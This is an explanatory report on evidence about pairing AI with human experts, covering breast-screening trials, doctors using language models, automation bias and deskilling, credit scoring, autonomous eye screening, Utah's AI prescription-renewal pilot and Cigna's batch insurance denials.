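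Other studies suggest that software can read mammograms about as well as radiologists, but that adding a radiologist still helps find more cancers. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported on a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute. AI alone led to the detection of 246 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, 261 for one radiologist with AI, and 269 for two with AI. Even when AI read alone, radiologists discussed the examinations it flagged before any woman was recalled. The study is still one of the few direct comparisons of AI with and without a human reader. Adding one radiologist to AI raised the number of cancers found by 6 per cent, but required that radiologist to read every mammogram.

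In Britain, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's software with the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms. The software identified 54 per cent of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, and the reader identified 44 per cent. The software would also have flagged 5.7 per cent of the women without cancer, while the reader flagged 4.8 per cent. When the researchers ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed so much from the old ones. A hospital that removed its radiologists would still need people to notice such changes.

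### What programmes allow

Lång and colleagues say the legal position of AI as the only reader is uncertain, and they kept the final decision with radiologists partly to meet established medical and legal requirements. In press material reproduced by ecancer, Gommers says the MASAI results do not support replacing health professionals, because AI-supported screening still needs at least one radiologist to read each mammogram.

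Official advice is more cautious than the trial. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest adding AI to double reading but advise against replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. Both recommendations are conditional, and the guidelines rate the evidence for them as very uncertain. The guidelines also favour tomosynthesis, but the Spanish software missed more cancers with it.

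New Italian guidelines suggest that AI should select which mammograms need two readers and which need one, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. The guidelines are not binding, and they advise against simply replacing the second reader with AI.

In Denmark's Capital Region, AI has been the first reader of all low-risk women's mammograms since May 2022, and one radiologist has been the second, as Vejborg (2026) explains in a presentation. Two radiologists read the other mammograms, and a radiologist always makes the final decision.

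The largest test of these arrangements is a British trial that plans to include 660,000 women. In one group, AI looks for cancers after the human reader has finished, and in another it sorts the mammograms by risk before anyone reads them, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. The University of Warwick says a human expert will read every image. The trial can therefore show how best to combine people with AI, but not whether a programme could safely do without human readers.

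### Hinton's forecast, ten years on

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would soon replace radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States has instead grown, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Semafor attributes this to AI making radiologists more effective and so increasing demand for them. But demand for scans has also been rising, which would create work for radiologists even without AI.

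Hinton was more accurate about the software than about the jobs. AI now matches radiologists at reading screening mammograms, but this reading is a small part of their work. The European guidelines suggest that each reader read between 3,500 and 11,000 screening mammograms a year, and 12 of the 16 radiologists in MASAI read at least 5,000. At 50 an hour, 5,000 mammograms take 100 hours a year, and even 11,000 take less than six working weeks. If AI took over all of this reading, radiologists would still have to examine the women it recalled, take biopsies and read other kinds of scan.

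Screening programmes may also use the time they save to screen more women. Many Italian regions don't yet offer mammograms to everyone aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, partly because they lack staff. Silvia Deandrea, who heads the Italian Mammography Screening Group, expects AI to let these regions cover both age groups. German programmes also expect more work as guidelines extend screening to these ages, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

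In American hospitals, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, as Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, points out. These hospitals have no second reading to drop, so they would have to remove the only reader to reduce radiologists' work substantially. Giving that reader an AI assistant may not help much. AuntMinnie reports that Emily Ambinder of Johns Hopkins and her colleagues found no significant change in cancer detection or recalls when single readers used an approved AI tool.

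Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, would like to remove that reader for many patients. He said in March 2026 that his hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" once regulation allows it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready*. AI would read mammograms first, and radiologists would check only the abnormal ones. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* reports that he asked other hospital chiefs whether they should press New York State to change its rules.

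Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health service, called Katz's plan unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Both men have a stake in the question, since Katz pays for radiologists and Brunner leads a department of them. The Spanish results make the plan seem more realistic than Brunner suggests, but in Córdoba two radiologists also read every mammogram that the software cleared, and they caught the 11 cancers it missed.

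## Doctors who consult AI on a diagnosis

When software suggests a diagnosis and a doctor decides, the hospital is relying on the doctor to keep the good suggestions and reject the bad ones. A study can show that doctors manage this only if doctors with AI outperform both AI alone and doctors without AI on the same cases.

In breast screening, one radiologist with AI found slightly more cancers than AI alone. Experiments on other tasks have mostly been less favorable to pairing a person with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, some on doctors and many on students or people hired online. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. That standard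 is a little harsh, because a lucky result for either one raises the score the pair has to beat.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the software did better alone. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the software 73 per cent, and people with the software 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the software 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the software's.

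The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination performed 0.27 SD worse than the better of the two alone. It performed 0.19 SD better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, although that gain was not statistically significant by itself. This fits poorly with the claim that AI takes over synthesis and checking first and leaves people the decisions, where they seem to add least.

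Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers up to October 2026. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 SD but fell 0.35 SD short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and did the calculations, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. Still, the earlier pattern recurs in an almost entirely new set of studies. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers can't tell whether dividing the work was the cause.

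### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known test on doctors is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4, 74 per cent for those without it, and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

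The trial included few doctors and cases, so its estimates are imprecise. The true effect of access to GPT-4 could be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, and GPT-4's own lead over the unaided doctors could be anywhere from 2 points to 30. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct advice from GPT-4 that contradicted it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

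In later trials, doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about what to do next for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues addressed the suspicion about prompting by setting up a version of GPT-4 to work through a diagnosis with the doctor, giving its opinion either before or after the doctor had formed one. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of these trials, doctors did better with either arrangement than with ordinary reference sources. But doctors with GPT-4 showed no clear advantage over GPT-4 alone in either trial.

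Doctors can now diagnose better with help from a language model, at least on written cases. It is less clear whether they add anything to what the model can do alone, and GPT-4, the model tested, is several generations old.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information, such as the patient's history, did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came partly from the same image.

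Suppose one in ten patients sent for a chest X-ray has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The doctor sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. That raises the odds to 3 to 9, a 25 per cent chance. Then the software flags the image, and its flags are nine times as common in patients with pneumonia. If she multiplies the odds by nine, she gets 27 to 9, or 75 per cent. But if the software flagged the image because of the same shadow, she has counted the shadow twice. The flag alone gives odds of 9 to 9, so the right answer is 50 per cent.

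Now suppose that she saw no shadow but heard a crackle through her stethoscope, and that the crackle is also three times as common in pneumonia. The software has only the X-ray, so the crackle is separate evidence and the correct estimate is 75 per cent. If she underweights the flag, treating it as three times as common in pneumonia instead of nine, she arrives at 50 per cent whether she saw the shadow or heard the crackle.

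| How the doctor uses the flag | She saw the same shadow | She heard a crackle |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 50% | 75% |
| Full weight, as separate evidence | 75% | 75% |
| Too little weight, as separate evidence | 50% | 50% |

Her two mistakes happen to cancel out with the shadow, but with the crackle they leave her doubting a strong case. Telling her to trust the software more would fix the second diagnosis but spoil the first. She needs to know which evidence the software has already used, and that is hard to find out.

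Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless doctors can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give each case either to a person or to AI, and only rarely to a person with AI. They reach the same conclusion in a version dated August 2026. A screening programme that lets software clear the low-risk mammograms partly divides cases this way, although radiologists there did well with AI's help on the rest.

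### What 46 doctors did with right and wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded how often doctors follow AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

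The paper doesn't compare these decisions with those of AI alone, but its counts make the comparison possible. CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent.

| | CORA was right (644) | CORA was wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473, of which 467 ended right | 48, of which 31 ended right |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171, of which 110 ended right | 44, of which none ended right |

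The doctors corrected 31 of CORA's 92 mistakes, all on questions they had already answered correctly themselves, but got 67 questions wrong that CORA had right. By the review rule they did harm, because the error rate rose from 12.5 per cent for CORA alone to 17.4 per cent with the doctors. However, they had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, which may have made them slower to change it.

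If doctors corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at those rates, they would improve on any system that is wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time. The questions came from existing question banks, which the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions from newer case reports that CORA had found enough evidence to answer, it was wrong 38 per cent of the time when built on Llama 4 and about 20 per cent when built on GPT-5. Nobody has tested whether the doctors' rates would hold on these questions, but if they did, the doctors would have improved the Llama 4 version's results and made the GPT-5 version's slightly worse.

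Doctors were more likely to accept CORA's mistakes when its citations seemed to support them. In cases where the doctor had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, the doctor switched to CORA's answer in 15 of 23 cases when the sources seemed to support that answer, but in only 2 of 25 when none did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, so the citations may not fully explain the difference. Links to sources are the usual remedy for AI's mistakes in both medicine and engineering, but they work only if the reader notices when a source doesn't support the answer.

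This study was not randomised, and everyone answered alone first, so a second look at the question could account for some of the improvement. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of AI for reading lung tissue samples, measured automation bias directly. Pathologists read samples both with and without AI, in random order. In 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2 per cent), they adopted a wrong answer from the AI and did worse as a result.

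That figure is small partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings. About one in ten of its mistakes did this kind of harm, and the rate must be higher among the samples that the pathologists would have read correctly by themselves. The harm from automation bias therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In an earlier randomised experiment, which *AI Consilium* also describes, Jabbour and colleagues gave doctors advice from a deliberately biased AI. The doctors' accuracy fell, and showing them visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

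### What a written case leaves out

Nearly all these tests start from a finished description of the patient. Somebody has already chosen the questions, examined the abdomen, ordered the blood test and left out irrelevant remarks. A real patient might say only that he has felt tired since the summer. If the doctor never asks about his travels or feels the lump in his neck, the software won't receive those facts, however well it reasons.

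A written case therefore already contains much of what a doctor contributes, and it tests the AI on the step where AI is strongest. On written cases AI does well at the decision, while some of the synthesis still needs someone in the room. This is nearly the reverse of the claim that AI takes over synthesis and checking first while people keep the consequential decisions. Agarwal and colleagues' finding that context helped the radiologists is consistent with this pattern.

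The person in the room with the patient may not have to be a doctor or have the final say. A nurse can listen to a chest and type what she hears into the AI. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years' training and a one-year internship already provide most primary care, and two large studies have tested what AI adds to their work.

### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reverses the usual order. A clinical officer examines the patient and enters notes, a diagnosis and a treatment, and GPT-4o checks each step in the background. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer can open or ignore, and red for a serious concern. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but may then carry on.

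*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the AI tool. Outside doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. A later trial put the cost of running the model at four cents a patient, so avoiding one diagnostic error would cost about 72 cents, not counting the cost of building the tool and persuading people to use it.

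In the first month, officers who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer red ones unresolved than officers who couldn't, although Penda's reviewers thought most of the alerts were good. Managers then coached the officers, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic and showed everyone how they ranked against their colleagues, which increased the effect. The share of visits in which officers triggered a red alert also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that they were learning from the tool.

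OpenAI makes the model, paid for the study, employs several of the study's authors and selected the doctors who did the rating. Those doctors saw only the notes, so an officer could look like a better clinician by writing fuller notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

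Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the tool again in a randomised trial with 103 officers and more than 9,000 patients, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome this time was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients with AI and 2.0 per cent without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured AI, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. An expert panel again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group more highly.

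Better decisions may have done little for patients because so many would have recovered anyway, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The researchers estimate that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions. This trial also left out the incentives that had increased use of the tool in the earlier study.

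The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. The officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought that the extent to which they followed it was justified in only 28 per cent of cases. An officer may have had good reasons that they did not record in the notes, such as something in the patient's manner, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the other 72 per cent.

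Neither study had a group in which AI worked alone, and such a group would be difficult to include because the AI had no information until an officer had questioned and examined the patient. The Kenyan evidence is a good argument for keeping a trained person with the patient, but a weaker one for letting that person overrule a red alert without giving a reason.

### When the AI is switched off

A doctor who can overrule the software also needs the skill to know when to do so. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with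 those done without AI in the three months after.

According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of their patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per patient did not change.

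The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because the doctors saw different patients in the two periods. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. But Zhou notes that the published report doesn't fully explain how patients ended up in the later group, and omits how long the doctors spent looking. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London adds that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may only have changed their habits.

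A Norwegian trial partly supports him. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, their rate was not statistically significantly different from where it started, but some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in that period.

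The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues replied to the Polish study in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They argue that doctors naturally practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and can put their attention to better use elsewhere. In their view, this is dangerous only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI fails or misleads them. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without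 it.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to raise a hypothesis, not settle one. They added that if using AI makes doctors less observant without it, the unaided doctors in a trial may perform worse than they used to, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when using AI and 36.7 per cent when working without it. Finding out how much of that gap comes from such a decline would require checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had recently been using AI.

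## Decisions given to software first: credit, insurance, eye screening and prescriptions

In the studies of diagnosis and colonoscopy, a doctor always made the final decision. At lenders and some eye clinics, people gather the information and software decides. Utah is testing whether software can also renew prescriptions without a doctor.

### Credit scores

A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Statisticians use the records of past borrowers to find which facts separate those who repaid from those who defaulted, and give each fact points. A borrower might gain points for ten years of prompt payments and lose some for a credit card close to its limit. Designers often scale the total so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment.

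Suppose that at a score of 620, ten borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and that every 40 points doubles those odds. Then

odds of repayment = 10 × 2^((score − 620) / 40)

so the odds are 20 to 1 at 660 and 40 to 1 at 700. A lender that earns $800 on a good car loan and loses $8,000 on a bad one breaks even at 10 to 1, so it should lend to anyone who scores above 620. If a default cost $16,000, the cut-off would be 660. Choosing the cut-off takes what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, but the lender exercises it once for all its customers. After that, the score is the decision.

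Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, launched its first general-purpose credit score in 1989. In 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from American lenders, introduced programs that combined the credit record with facts such as the borrower's income and deposit. Each program either accepted an application or referred it to a human underwriter. By the early 2000s lenders ran most mortgage applications through such programs, while their staff still collected pay slips, tax returns and property valuations.

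This reverses the order in the sequence claim, largely because of the technology of the time. A 1995 computer could easily weigh twenty numbers but could not read a tax return. Language models can read one, so a lender starting today might well automate the paperwork first. The order seems to depend on the form of the information as well as on how serious an error would be.

The software also decided better than people did, as far as anyone has measured. In *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002), Gates, Perry and Zorn found that Freddie Mac's program predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served poorly. Freddie Mac employed some of the researchers, but independent work reached a similar conclusion. In *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (2013), Einav, Jenkins and Levin estimated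 that automated scoring raised a car finance company's profits by roughly $1,000 a loan. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering larger loans to safe ones.

Credit scores have done worse where people stopped gathering information properly. Before the financial crisis, investors were more willing to buy subprime mortgages from borrowers who scored above 620. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues compared borrowers with poorly documented loans just above and just below that score. Those above it defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often, although they should have been slightly safer. The likely reason is that lenders took less care over loans they could easily sell.

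A lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Mistaken refusals may be more common in some groups than others. Blattner and Nelson found in *How Costly is Noise?* that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers, partly because their credit records contain less information.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Treatment works best early, when there are often no symptoms, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first AI to do this screening alone. The FDA said at the time that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year.

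The system, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, works in an ordinary doctor's office. An assistant photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No specialist reads the images. If the images are too poor for the software to judge, the patient should see an eye doctor.

In 2018, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported the trial behind the decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them (87 per cent). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90 per cent). Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system,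 but the researchers set the targets in advance and the software's results exceeded those targets.

The software cleared 581 people, including the 25 missed cases, so about one all-clear in 23 was wrong. If only a tenth of a clinic's patients had the disease, the same accuracy would mean about one wrong all-clear in 65. A specialist reading every image might catch some of the missed cases, but the trial did not test that. For a patient who would otherwise have skipped the examination, the alternative to the software is no test.

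That matters more than accuracy in a later trial of 164 young people with diabetes. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues offered half of them the AI test during a routine visit and referred the rest to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of the others. Patients had little chance to miss an examination offered during a visit, and that convenience is the reason to put the machine in the clinic.

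The company accepts liability for the software's mistakes when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI should do so. A doctor who tests an unsuitable patient or ignores a positive result is still responsible for that.

Permission to use AI eye tests and insurance coverage for them did not lead to rapid adoption. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, a 2023 study, found only about 15,000 claims for the tests in a large national database by mid-2023. About 38 million people in the United States have diabetes.

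### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let an AI from the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions, a task state law reserves for licensed professionals. The state can waive such rules for a limited trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. The AI may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, ranging from vitamin D and ibuprofen to antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It may not renew controlled substances, start a drug or change a dose.

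A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to one of Doctronic's doctors. Because AI both gathers the information and makes the decision, the Utah case conflicts with the claim that people keep the consequential decisions more than with the claim that AI takes over synthesis and checking first.

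The agreement withdraws the doctor in stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
- After that, doctors review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports instead that the company will check only 10 per cent of cases in the middle stage.

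A doctor's name can still appear on a prescription renewal that no doctor has considered. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to discipline Doctronic's doctors for relying on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber". An engineer in responsible charge could lose her licence for putting her name on work she had not considered.

Patients keep their right to sue. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that malpractice insurance covers the AI, but insurance doesn't settle who is at fault. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not worked out whether the company has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

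The state published results for the first five months in May. The table applies its percentages, as Fierce Healthcare reports them, to 1,000 requests.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second thought renewal appropriate | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor thought the information sufficient | 22 |
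| AI passed the case to a doctor, who agreed that it should | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | 87 |

If the AI had worked alone, it would have issued 720 renewals, including 65 that the first doctor would have delayed. It is unclear how many of those 65 were mistakes, because the second doctor usually agreed with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

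The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the AI had collected. If the AI had not asked about dizziness, for example, they would not have known that a patient kept falling. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Small samples can't rule out rare harm. Even if none of the first 250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2 per cent. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the limit would still be about 0.24 per cent.

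The state's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had begun. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day, noting that a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That addressed the immediate concern, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later stages, when a doctor no longer approves each renewal.

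Whether the program makes renewals safer depends largely on how they work without AI. Doctronic says that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a program that asks eight sets of questions could be safer than a busy doctor who clicks "approve". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly argues that requiring full health records would hold the AI to a standard that other ways of renewing don't meet. Comparing the two requires data on how often ordinary renewals go wrong, but the trial has no group of patients who renew in the usual way.

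Seven months in, doctors in Utah were still reviewing every renewal, so the state had not yet automated the decision. It has removed one drug from the list and set up a working group with the board. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's trials also included products from Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on. Mello has warned about this kind of "scope creep", in which approval of one modest use quickly leads to many others.

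### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used a system called PxDx in some of these reviews. The system checked each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it, and sent claims that didn't match to a company doctor for denial. Former Cigna doctors said that they signed the denials in batches without opening a patient's file, and one said that it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

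According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often paid the claim. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Proper medical review would have used up that saving. The law required a doctor to approve denials, and PxDx reduced the cost of that approval to almost nothing.

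PxDx, which Cigna introduced more than a decade before the report, is a list of permitted combinations and involves no modern AI. Cigna (2025) denies in court that it is an algorithm. The case is still useful evidence about sign-off, because a qualified person formally made every decision but, on this account, hardly affected any of them.

Cigna disputes the account. It says that the system speeds up payment for routine tests, that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, and that its doctors could see the diagnosis code, the procedure and the relevant policy. It adds that patients had already received the care, so the denials affected only who paid. The doctors may well have been right to refuse most of the claims. But one patient, himself a doctor, appealed to Cigna over a $350 vitamin D test and lost. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary.

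Patients sued Cigna in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim for benefits but let others proceed, including a claim that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients also rely on a California law that, they say, requires licensed physicians rather than computers to decide medical necessity. Two named plaintiffs remain. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can cover everyone affected. The court had set a trial for November 2027. No judge has ruled on whether the reviews were lawful.

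California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. These laws require more than a signature, but regulators can enforce them only if insurers' records show what the doctor read and for how long.

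Under the rules in both California and Utah, a patient should get a human decision before being refused, though the two states seem to be moving in opposite directions. California restricts software that refuses care but lets insurers approve claims automatically. Utah lets an AI approve prescription renewals, and a doctor handles the cases it won't approve.

### Why these decisions

Credit, eye screening and prescription renewals involve many similar cases, a measurable outcome, a limit on the loss from one error, and a person to take the hard cases. Insurance denials fit this pattern less well.

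| Decision | Does anyone learn of errors? | Loss from one error | Who takes hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Yes for approved loans, no for refusals | The unpaid loan, or a refusal the applicant didn't deserve | A human underwriter |
| Eye screening | Often at a later examination | Disease that goes untreated, usually until the next test | An eye specialist |
| Prescription renewal | Partly, through doctors' reviews | Up to 90 days on the wrong drug | A company doctor |
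| Insurance denial | Only if the patient appeals | A bill, typically of a few hundred dollars | The patient has to appeal |

The limits on losses are looser than they look, because ninety days on the wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill someone and an eye can deteriorate in a year. But the limits are tight enough for a regulator to run a trial and stop it. The low-risk mammograms that software cleared in Córdoba share the same features.

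An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may save money unless the patient appeals, whereas a lender that approves a bad loan loses money and so has a reason to improve its credit scoring. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Suppose a tenth of its 17,800 nerve-test denials were wrong and 5 per cent of those patients appealed. Cigna would have to correct 89 cases, and its error rate would appear to be 0.5 per cent rather than 10. The insurer therefore has little reason to pay for a careful doctor under the review rule.

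People who think AI takes over synthesis and checking first can reply that these decisions are routine and that experts still make the consequential ones. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, distinguishes administrative from clinical work instead. He says AI can help with administrative work but "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions" (Fortune, 2026). Utah's doctors and officials disagree about prescription renewals because a renewal can be both administrative and clinical.

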